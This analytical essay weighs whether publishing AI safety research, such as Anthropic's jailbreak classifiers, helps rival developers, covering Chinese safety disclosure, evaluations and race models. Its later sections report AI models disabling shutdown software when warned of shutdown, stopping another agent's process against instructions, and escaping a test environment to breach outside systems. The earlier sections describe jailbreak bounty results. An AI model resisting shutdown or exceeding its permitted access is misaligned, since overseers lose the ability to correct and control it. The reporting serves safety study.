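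The new system looks at questions and answers together, in two stages. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula that multiplies the main model's internal signals by learned weights and adds them up. Because the main model computes those signals anyway, the probe costs almost nothing. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier, or roughly 20,000 times fewer. Only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5 per cent of the total, go on to a separate classifier. For those, the system combines the two scores:

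$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

A higher score means the exchange is more likely to be harmful. Anyone can copy the two weights, but they suit Anthropic's probe and classifier. A probe also works only on the model whose signals it was trained on, so a competitor has to train its own, and probably has to train another for each new model.

Over a month of real traffic, the redesigned system flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges. Anthropic estimates that the system increases computing by about 1 per cent. Testers spent another 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to break it and found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

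The evidence for lower cost is stronger than the evidence for better protection. Testers had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the earlier design. At that rate, they would have found about four in the 198,000 attempts on the new one, so finding only one is encouraging but could partly be luck. An intermediate version, without the probe, also held up against the ordinary testers, but experts outside the bounty programme later found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and a lot of effort. All these figures come from the company that built and sells the system, although UK AISI and CAISI also tested versions of it.

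The successor paper shows that published research can reduce running costs as well as research costs. A competitor could learn from the first paper how to build a safeguard that adds almost a quarter to its running costs, and from the second how to cut that increase to about 1 per cent. For a company that spends $100 million a year on running its models, the safeguard's annual cost would fall from $23.7 million to about $1 million. Each developer still has to pay to run its own safeguard, but the lower cost might lead a less safety-minded competitor to use one.

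### What a competitor would still have to build

| Stage | What Anthropic's papers provide | What a competitor has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The design, the reasons for it and some of its failures | Engineers who can follow it |
| Reimplementation | The training procedure, minus some details withheld for security | Its own code and its own classifier models |
| Data | Sample rules and a way to generate examples | Rules for its own services, and possibly a million or more examples |
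| Integration | Measurements and some reported mistakes | Thresholds suited to its own traffic, and a probe for each model |
| Operation | A design that adds about 1 per cent to computing costs | The computing, and repeated testing as attackers adapt |

Developers can easily underestimate the work of integrating a classifier into their software. During Anthropic's first bounty programme, one tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful answer, but a software error let up to 128 more tokens through afterwards. A competitor that reproduced the classifier perfectly could make the same kind of mistake in its own software and would find it only by testing the whole system.

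An outside company has already tried to rebuild the safeguard from the published work. In July 2026 the American company Astroware AI and a partner institute in India released an open-weight classifier, described in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). They took three ideas from Sharma and colleagues: written rules that drive the training, model-generated examples, and serious attention to harmless content. They had to write their own rules, with 46 policies and 2,940 subcategories, and assemble about 1.26 million examples. Anthropic had released no weights for them to start from, so they built on Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Astroware could therefore use work that Anthropic and Alibaba had paid for without repeating it.

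HaloGuard appeared 18 months after Anthropic's first paper, but nobody outside Astroware knows when work on it began, so the gap is a poor measure of how long the work takes. The first release judged only users' questions. Four months later, *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) introduced a version that checks answers as the model writes them. In tests on seven public benchmarks, the smaller of the two original models missed 9.5 per cent of harmful questions and wrongly flagged 4.3 per cent of harmless ones. Astroware reports that this was the best average result of any open classifier it compared. These are the company's own figures, and they are weak evidence of how the system would fare against thousands of hours of paid attack. Astroware reproduced the approach from Anthropic's paper, but Anthropic's evidence of robustness applies only to Anthropic's own system.

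Alibaba's experience suggests that the cost of data is similar for a large developer. Its team trained Qwen3Guard on more than 1.19 million examples, some of them labelled by people. The team also found that small choices in preparing the data mattered. When it doubled the share of safe examples, the model began to let through borderline requests that it had previously classified as unsafe. Alibaba reported this finding, but engineers make many such choices and few papers record them all. Alibaba released Qwen3Guard under a licence that lets anyone use it, so an American start-up can skip the data collection if it is content with Alibaba's categories.

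Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers became more robust as they used larger models and more training data. A competitor with less computing power could therefore follow the paper exactly and still end up with weaker protection. One with plenty of computing power and an experienced team would lose much less, which suggests that the leading Chinese developers could use the papers more easily than a small company could. These developers can also practise fitting the safeguard on their own models, whereas the nuclear engineers of the 1990s needed to examine someone else's secret design.

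The classifiers also protect a model only where the developer runs it, because they are separate from the model. A developer that releases open weights can use them to guard its own chatbot, but not the copies that other people download.

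## What American and Chinese developers publish and adopt

The leading Chinese developers have the engineers and computing power to rebuild safeguards from American papers, but until autumn 2026 there was little public evidence that most of them had. American developers disclosed more about the safety of their models, which were also better at refusing dangerous requests in tests. Chinese developers gave away more that competitors can use directly, especially the weights of their best models.

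### Safety papers

Chinese research on the safety of advanced AI has grown quickly from a small base. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that specialises in AI safety, counted an average of nearly 15 technical papers a month over the previous six months. Eleven research groups produced a substantial portion of them. Concordia AI figures cited in *Nathan Goes to China*, from the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, show growth from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 by mid-2026.

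Chinese safety researchers use foreign work. The Cognitive Revolution found them crediting METR and Redwood Research, two American non-profits, and Apollo Research, a British one. They also publish their own results, so this looks more like ordinary science than free riding.

Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, and that it has stayed in first place. Most American safety papers still have no foreign co-author. The data exclude 2023 and 2024, which were incomplete, so they offer little evidence about collaboration since ChatGPT's release.

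Paper counts are a poor measure of investment. A short paper by two students counts as much as Anthropic's first paper on Constitutional Classifiers, for which outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype. Companies also pay for safety work that never becomes a paper, such as fitting a safeguard to a product and running it. National counts also mix companies with universities, and we can't infer DeepSeek's safety budget from papers published by Chinese universities.

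It isn't always clear which country should get credit for a paper. Bill Gates set up Microsoft Research Asia in China in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. A paper from that institute could reasonably count as American or Chinese.

### What Chinese developers disclosed

The largest review of safety disclosure by Chinese AI developers comes from SemiAnalysis, a Californian firm that sells research on chips and AI. It examined 857 models that nine developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent. Only nine models had one at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

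Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes how the researchers searched the model cards, launch notes and technical reports for 741 product models and 116 research models. They looked for a figure or a substantive finding on matters such as harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the company had trained or tested a model for safety didn't count.

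The researchers also counted a result only for the specific size and version of the model tested. If a company released a model in eight sizes and published safety tests only for the largest, SemiAnalysis would record one disclosure in eight releases, though many readers would say that the company had reported on its model. This rule lowers the percentage, most for companies that release many versions, and SemiAnalysis warns against using its figures to rank companies by safety.

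The 3.6 per cent figure includes any model with even a single test result, so it overstates the share of models with a safety report, which is how people sometimes describe it. The review gives no American figures for comparison. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches, but they too would score well below 100 per cent if every version were counted separately.

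SemiAnalysis also found that, at the time of its review, no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public test results covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct a system or shut it down. This finding doesn't depend on how one counts versions, and it fits a second-hand figure cited by Anthropic that 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation. Anthropic adds that none of the 13 had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

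Developers can test a model and keep the results to themselves. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of safety testing in the system card for DeepSeek V3.2 in December 2025, but acknowledged that the company might have done tests without sharing them. According to Arab 48, DeepSeek says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks. Chinese regulators also see material that the public doesn't. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* describes a formal registry for AI services, with security assessments that cover the content Chinese censors care about. A company can therefore spend a good deal on satisfying the regulator without producing anything that foreign readers can see.

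In January 2025, a Carnegie Endowment researcher saw a "surprising consensus" on safety among leading American and Chinese developers (Singer, 2025). Chinese companies signed domestic commitments that closely resembled those made by developers from around the world at a 2024 summit in Seoul. But according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and compliance in other countries was also patchy.

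### How the models behaved in tests

Tests of a developer's models give some evidence of whether it used a published safety method, which disclosure counts can't show. The best-known figure is from CAISI, the US government's testing centre, which tried a common jailbreaking technique on DeepSeek's May 2025 model, R1-0528. Anthropic reports that the model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for CAISI's American reference models.

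CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the controls on chip exports to China, so it has an institutional interest in the comparison. That is a reason to repeat the test, though slightly unfair testing could not explain a gap of 86 percentage points. A more serious limitation is that the figure covers only one kind of attack. American developers may have trained their models against that technique in particular, and a different one could produce a smaller gap. The model tested is also now a year and a half old. CAISI has since assessed newer Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, whose capabilities, security and safeguards it examined in a 2026 study.

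Chinese testers, who have no incentive to favour American companies, have also found weaknesses. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated institute, published tests of 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, it rated nine models as medium risk and only four as lower risk. CAICT anonymises most of its results, so readers often can't tell which developer's model has a problem. A brief in the newsletter AI Safety in China describes another test by a state-affiliated think tank, which found that most of the coding models it examined lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

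### When free methods go unused

A developer that ignores a published safety method may be careless, but it isn't free riding on that method or using it to catch up with the publisher. OpenAI published its InstructGPT research three years before DeepSeek released R1-0528. If DeepSeek's model complied with nearly every malicious request, lack of access to the research is unlikely to be the reason.

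DeepSeek used Constitutional AI in training V3, apparently because it made the model better. This suggests selective free riding, in which a competitor adopts the safety research that helps it compete and ignores the rest. Such selectivity limits how much competitive advantage the publisher loses, but it also weakens the argument that publishing makes everyone's models safer.

Loss of ability doesn't seem to be a sufficient explanation. In September 2025 Huawei and Zhejiang University released DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 that they had trained to be safer. According to the Hong Kong news service etnet's *華為與浙大發布安全版DeepSeek模型* (2025), it lost less than 1 per cent of R1's performance on general tests and resisted nearly 100 per cent of ordinary harmful questions, but only a little over 40 per cent of jailbreaks such as role play and coded text. Those are the developers' own figures, and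 their 14 categories of harm include politically sensitive speech. Even so, a team outside DeepSeek made its model noticeably safer with little loss of ability, and anyone can download the result.

Other reasons seem more plausible. Developers of open-weight models may see little point in adding strong safeguards that users can remove. SemiAnalysis notes that China's binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to assess risks based on a model's capabilities. Both reasons would still apply if American developers stopped publishing.

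### The changes of autumn 2026

Several Chinese developers changed their practice within a few months of one another. Tencent, which owns WeChat, released its model Hy4 on 4 November. *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (Sunil and Baptista) reports that the company restricted the model's cyber training to defensive work, such as finding and fixing software flaws, and left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. Tencent's own specialists then tested Hy4 and found no sign of increased cyber risk. The company also concluded that the model could not meaningfully help with harmful biological experiments.

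Tencent promised to publish a fuller safety report when it released the weights. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg opinion column of 1 December, Thorbecke (2026) describes the report as an 81-page system card with independent evaluations of the most serious risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. Tencent had brought in two outside testers: Alice, an Israeli-American start-up, and Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University. Under SemiAnalysis's stricter measure, a report published after launch would still count as late, though the in-house findings that Tencent announced on launch day might qualify.

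DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to assess whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control. According to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*, which draws on the *South China Morning Post*, DeepSeek promised not to revise or block the findings. Concordia AI found that the model had a "limited capacity" to copy itself or deceive its creators but sometimes resisted attempts to shut it down. The August version of V4 Pro was substantially safer than the April version.

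A consultancy that hopes for more such work has a reason to go easy on a client, even one that has promised not to interfere. That makes Fangcun AI's test of another DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, useful. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that Fangcun received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, and ran its 34 evaluations through the service that any customer can use. The model did better than earlier V4 systems in several of them, including scenarios involving blackmail.

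The model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests when Fangcun warned it that a shutdown was imminent. This fell to 2 per cent when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In one long task, the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, although its instructions forbade interfering with it. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

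Other companies changed how they release models. Thorbecke reports that Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Z.ai did security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages. Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed. Staged release offers limited protection once the last stage is over. Researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks.

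Tencent and Moonshot gave up some of their models' abilities to adopt these measures, and Z.ai gave up some time. A competitor that adopts such practices from American developers therefore puts itself at a slight disadvantage, unless customers reward it for being careful. The new practices don't show how much each company now spends on safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* mentions a new safety department at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, which would be a real investment, but neither the size of its staff nor its budget is public.

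State-backed research started earlier. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a plan for managing severe AI risks, together with test results that, according to AI Frontiers, build on global best practices. The laboratory also produced a roughly 100-page safety assessment of about 20 Chinese and Western models. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI, that its concerns and results were similar to those of Western laboratories. More recently, a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models, and Thorbecke reports that it found the basic ingredients of a loss of control already present. American developers can read this work as easily as Chinese developers can read American research.

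### Gaps on the American side

The American record is uneven. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives failing grades to xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe, with Mistral last. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) had put xAI and Meta in the same second tier as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and concluded that even the strongest companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight.

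The institute is an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, so it has a reason to grade every company harshly. Its grades also reward transparency, which favours companies that publish a lot. Neither point explains why xAI does so much worse than Anthropic. Both companies are American, so the gap between them is a good reason to be careful with national averages.

American developers that usually publish safety reports have also skipped or delayed them. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a compilation by volunteers, reports that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report.

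Publishing a safety report doesn't guarantee safe practice. OpenAI publishes long system cards, yet in July 2026 its models escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal, according to The Indian Express. Comparing the companies' documents makes OpenAI look far safer than DeepSeek. These incidents don't reverse that judgement, but they show how much the documents can leave out.

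### What American developers take from China

Chinese publications have mostly helped American developers make models more capable or cheaper. The clearest example is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used for V3.

In reinforcement learning, the training program needs a measure of what counts as a good score for a given question, since 0.6 might be excellent on a hard mathematics problem and poor on an easy one. The algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT trains an additional neural network, the "critic", to estimate the model's expected score. The critic is typically as large as the model, so training it takes a lot of memory and computation.

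GRPO does without the critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the program compares each answer's score with the group's average. If the answers receive scores r₁ to r_G, the training signal for answer i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model tries a problem four times and gets it right once, scoring 1 for the right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer gets a signal of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then strongly reinforces the right answer. If three of the four answers are right, each right answer gets only about +0.58 and the wrong one gets about −1.73. If all the answers score the same, there is no signal, so developers look for problems that the model solves some of the time.

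American developers adopted the algorithm quickly. In 2025 Nvidia used GRPO to train its Llama-Nemotron Ultra reasoning model, and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, used it for Tülu 3.1. Nvidia also trained its model on answers written by DeepSeek-R1, a practice called distillation, which DeepSeek's licence permits. OpenAI and Anthropic reveal too little about their training for outsiders to know whether they use GRPO, or how much it would be worth to them.

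GRPO is capabilities research, but it can also serve safety, because the scores can reward a model for refusing a dangerous request. An American developer that used it to teach refusals would be applying Chinese capabilities research to safety, roughly the reverse of what DeepSeek seems to have done with Constitutional AI.

Open weights help competitors more than published research does. Other American companies besides Astroware build on them. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese models have gained traction with American companies, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants more open American models to counter them. In the week after its release, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed about 33.6 trillion tokens and was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform that offers developers many companies' models.

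Chinese models have helped with American security. Hugging Face used one to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute*.

Chinese developers have their own reasons to release open models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that these models strengthen Chinese industry by making it cheap to use AI in factories, logistics and robotics. The commission advises Congress and tends to see Chinese policy as a threat, but its argument is similar to the one for publishing safety research, which is that a company can give something away and still benefit.

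### How Anthropic explains the narrow gap

In May 2026 Anthropic argued that Chinese models were so close behind American ones because Chinese developers had world-class talent and used two workarounds for their shortage of advanced chips.

One workaround is to divert restricted American chips to China or use them remotely in other countries. Anthropic cites a case in which American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. American export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) also finds that Chinese developers still rely largely on foreign chips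 outside China to train their most advanced models.

The other workaround is distillation. Anthropic also says that Chinese developers use American models as tools in their own research.

The list doesn't include published safety research. Anthropic recommends closing the loopholes in chip controls, stopping distillation and promoting American AI abroad, and it doesn't suggest publishing less safety research.

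Anthropic isn't neutral. It publishes a lot of safety research, so it has reason to overlook any help its own papers gave competitors, but it also wants the American lead to grow, so it has good reason to look for leaks. Its list is also incomplete, because it leaves out research and models that American companies gave away legally. Stanford HAI notes that many Chinese developers initially built their models on Llama, whose weights Meta had released to the public. The list omits Llama even though it was probably far more useful to those developers than any safety paper, so the absence of safety research from the list doesn't by itself prove that the research made no difference.

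Anthropic's account of the chip shortage is better evidence. It cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will provide only 4 per cent as much computing power in 2026 as Nvidia's. If a lack of computing power holds Chinese developers back, they benefit most from publications that let them do more with less of it. GRPO does that, and it came from China. Constitutional AI mainly reduces the need for human labelling, and a safety classifier takes computing power that a developer could have used for something else.

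## When sharing lowers total risk and when it does not

A competitor that adopts a published safety method may become both less dangerous and harder to beat. The publisher gains from the first change, because a rival's failure could harm it too, and loses from the second. Publishing pays when the gain is larger than the loss:

$$H \times (p_{\text{withheld}} - p_{\text{published}}) > C$$

H is the harm to the publisher if the rival's system fails badly, and C is the publisher's competitive loss from publishing, measured in the same units. The two probabilities are the chance of such a failure if the publisher withholds the method and the chance if it publishes the method.

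The probability may fall by less than the method's direct effect, because the rival can react to the method. It may cut its own safety spending now that somebody else has done the work, which is crowding out. It may also take more risk, for example by testing a model for three months instead of six because the new safeguard makes the release seem safer. That is risk compensation. The change that matters to the publisher is therefore

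$$\text{net fall} = \text{direct improvement} - \text{crowding out} - \text{risk compensation}$$

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the rival's failure would do the publisher 100 units of harm and that publishing would do it 2 units of competitive harm. The rival has a 10 per cent chance of failure without the method and would have a 5 per cent chance with it, if it changed nothing else. But it cuts its own safety research, which adds 2 percentage points, and releases its models sooner, which adds another 1.5. Its chance of failure is then 8.5 per cent. Publishing therefore reduces the publisher's expected harm from the rival's failure by only 1.5 units, less than the 2 units of competitive harm, so the publisher does better by withholding the method.

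If the rival keeps up its safety spending but still releases sooner, its chance of failure is 6.5 per cent. The benefit is then 3.5 percentage points, so publishing lowers total risk.

| How the rival reacts | Chance of failure after publication | Benefit if the harm is 100 | Harm at which a cost of 2 breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | 5 | 40 |
| Takes more risk | 6.5% | 3.5 | 57 |
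| Takes more risk and cuts its own safety spending | 8.5% | 1.5 | 133 |

If the harm is below 40, the publisher should withhold even if the rival doesn't react. If the harm is 1,000, publishing is worth 15 even in the worst row. If the method gives away so little that the competitive loss is only 1, publishing is better in all three rows at the original harm of 100.

People who fear that a rival's AI could cause a global catastrophe will put H very high. Many of them also think that losing the race would be terrible, which raises C. Suppose losing would be half as bad for the publisher as the rival's failure, a harm of 50. If C is 2, publishing lowers the publisher's chance of winning by 4 percentage points. That seems like a large drop for a paper on refusing dangerous requests, though perhaps not for something like RLHF.

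The answer also depends on whose harm counts. A company that considers only its own losses will set H lower than its government would, and the government will set it lower than someone who counts harm to everyone. From the company's point of view, it can therefore be right to withhold a method even when sharing it would leave the world better off.

Crowding out also requires the rival to have safety research it can cut. A developer that spends almost nothing on safety is the most unfair free rider, but publication can hardly reduce its effort further. The effect should be larger for a competitor with a serious safety team working on the same problem. Publication can also prompt new spending. For example, Astroware read Anthropic's work on classifiers and then paid to build its own.

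### What developers know about each other

Much of the formal work on AI races builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 succeeds 70 per cent of the time and causes a disaster the other 30 per cent.

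A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − e if another team does, where e is the "enmity" between them. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The leading team then chooses a safety level of

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. The second team could overtake by cutting its own safety, so the leader cuts safety until overtaking is no longer worth the risk. A leader that is far ahead can afford to be careful.

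If teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take the biggest risks. But a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. If teams don't know even their own capabilities, they can't tell whether cutting corners would help, so they are more careful. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Conditions | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
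|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A higher μ means skill matters more relative to cutting corners. In every row, risk is lowest when teams know no one's position, including their own. Making every team's position public can be safer or riskier than letting each team know only its own.

The information in this model is about how capable each team is. The model includes no safety methods to share, so its result is not an argument against publishing safety research. The result applies best to benchmark scores and the parts of a system card that show how strong an AI model is. A paper on training an AI model to refuse requests reveals much less about which team is ahead.

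The publication inequality leaves out the publisher's own safety, which the formula for the leader includes. Suppose enmity is 1 and a publication narrows the leader's lead from 0.50 to 0.45. The leader's chance of causing a disaster then rises from 50 to 55 per cent. Those probabilities are extreme, but even a small rise could cancel the benefit of a safer rival. A publisher that expects to hurry when its lead shrinks should count the added risk against publishing.

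In this model the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager added luck, so a team with a lower score sometimes wins. They found that making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private unless small leads are very likely to decide the race. In their main example, public and private capabilities are equally safe when a lead of 0.1 gives a team about a 65 per cent chance of winning.

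One of their examples is the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that crowding out always dominates. In one version of their model, the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster. When others invest less in safety, a country then benefits less from its own caution, because it may suffer a disaster anyway. By the same logic, making a rival safer could give the publisher more reason to be careful.

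### When a laggard gambles

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model a race over time in which two states learn about a new technology in three steps. At each point a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it has reached the second step, deploy a weaker version it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. At the third step the technology is safe. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

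A laggard gambles on its unsafe technology when losing would be very bad for it and the technology has a decent chance of winning. One condition can partly make up for the other, so a more hostile laggard will gamble on weaker technology. If a laggard that would gamble catches up, it can compete with a version it understands better, and the risk falls. A laggard waits if it is only moderately hostile or its technology is too weak to win. Catching up makes that laggard more willing to deploy, so the risk rises.

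Helping a laggard can therefore reduce or increase risk, depending on how far behind it starts. A gap of three to eight months suggests that the leading Chinese developers are capable rather than hopeless laggards, but the model provides no way to convert months into steps of knowledge. A general gain in knowledge is also closer to a safety method with a large capability spillover than to safety papers in general.

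### When making a technology safer backfires

Stafford and colleagues use the same model to study safety research directly, by lowering the chance that the most powerful version causes a disaster. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state leads by a step. Suppose each use of the most powerful version a state can build has a 21 per cent chance of causing a disaster. That risk is enough to make both states wait, and if the laggard catches up, they use only the weaker version. The overall chance of a disaster before the race ends is then about 4 per cent.

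Now suppose shared safety research cuts the danger of each use from 21 per cent to 16. Both states decide that the powerful version is worth the risk and deploy it straight away, and the overall chance of a disaster rises to about 17 per cent. Even if the research cut the danger of each use to 5 per cent, the lowest value the example allows, the overall risk would be slightly above 5 per cent, still higher than when both states thought the technology too dangerous to use.

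When enmity is higher, states are already more willing to deploy the dangerous version. Safety research is then less likely to tempt them into deploying, so it is more likely to reduce the total risk. This suggests that sharing safety research with a reckless rival can be better than sharing it with a cautious one, although the recklessness itself makes the race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes delay sharing a safety advance until it is large enough to reduce risk substantially. Their advice concerns weapons, and they don't claim that sharing is generally harmful.

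Risk compensation usually has a milder effect, according to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. The announcement describes a related model by Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and others, in which developers choose a point on a curve between safety and performance. A safety breakthrough shared with everyone shifts the curve. Developers then give up some of the added safety for more performance so they can outcompete their rivals, and under some conditions they give up all of it. Total risk rises only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers a rise highly unlikely in practice.

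The large jump in the three-step model seems to come partly from giving states only two or three versions to choose from, which means a small safety improvement can make a state switch to a much more dangerous version. A real developer could make smaller changes, such as releasing a model a few weeks sooner or loosening one safeguard, so these changes seem more likely to offset part of the safety gain than to reverse it completely.

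If a company already builds the most capable system it can, it also can't respond to a safety improvement by building a more capable one, so its systems become safer. Modeling Cooperation notes an exception for safety research that helps developers build more capable systems. RLHF would be a likely example, unlike a classifier that only blocks dangerous answers.

### Evidence from an experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simple race. In each round, a player chose "Safe", which moved them one step, or "Unsafe", which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

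The researchers found no significant difference in how often players chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 60 per cent rather than 90, a comparison they had planned in advance. If people adjusted their behaviour closely to the danger, the 60 per cent group should have chosen Unsafe more often. Players in the 10 per cent group did seem to take more risks, but the difference was not statistically significant in an analysis of choices after the first round.

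An opponent's behaviour mattered more. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. They also seemed to take more risks when behind, though that effect was significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Both findings need to be replicated because they come from exploratory analyses the researchers ran after finding nothing in their planned tests.

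The experiment is mild evidence that rivals copy each other's recklessness, and against strong risk compensation. If that carries over to companies, a method that visibly makes one developer more careful could make others more careful too. But the participants risked only their own winnings, while an AI developer also puts other people at risk, and a company's board may weigh risks differently from the 338 players.

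### Safety and speed

The most recent model, in the economist Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), suggests that safety effort can't do much while developers keep racing. In the model, three companies compete through the period in which AI systems take over AI research. In the main scenario, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Making every company put 25 per cent of its computing power into safety, up from 5 per cent, lowers that chance to 53.6 per cent. A common limit on capabilities research stretches the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 4.1 per cent.

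The 75 per cent figure is an assumption taken from another group's scenario, so the comparison is more informative than the numbers. Gan finds that competition for the commercial prize explains most of the speed in this scenario. If every company published its capabilities findings immediately, none could get ahead, so in the model they would all slow down to the coordinated pace. In practice, companies publish late and withhold a lot, and foreign rivals can read what they publish without publishing anything themselves.

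The competitive harm from publishing is more complicated than the inequality implies. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader hurries when a publication narrows its lead, while in Gan's model all the companies slow down when everyone is fully open. One company publishing alone seems closer to the first case. The inequality also treats publication as a one-off decision, so it leaves out deals in which a rival gets knowledge in return for restraint.

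### How well the models fit AI developers

Each model treats a developer or a country as a single actor that weighs safety against winning. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that this approach is very useful in some situations and poor in others, because the political feasibility of a safety measure may not depend mainly on how much usefulness is lost. Inside a company, a published method can give managers a reason to cut the safety team or give the safety team a reason to demand what a competitor already has, and a single-actor model can't show which will happen.

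Safety involves several kinds of risk, and reducing one may not reduce the others. A classifier might make a chatbot less likely to help someone make a chemical weapon without affecting whether the underlying model resists being shut down. If the developer then releases its next model sooner because the classifier works well, the risk of chemical weapons misuse falls but the risk from a model resisting shutdown rises. To apply the inequality properly, a publisher would have to estimate how much publishing changes the probability of each kind of failure and multiply each change by the harm that failure would do.

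Some models omit crowding out, the quantity that matters most here. In Gan's main model, safety effort is fixed, so companies can't cut it when somebody else publishes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race between the United States and China, leaves the choice of safety investment to a companion paper. None of these models is evidence of how much crowding out happens, and there seems to be no published estimate of it for AI developers. The 2 points assumed for crowding out in the worked example could just as well be 0 or 4. At 0 the publisher should publish, and at 4 publication would slightly increase the rival's chance of failure.

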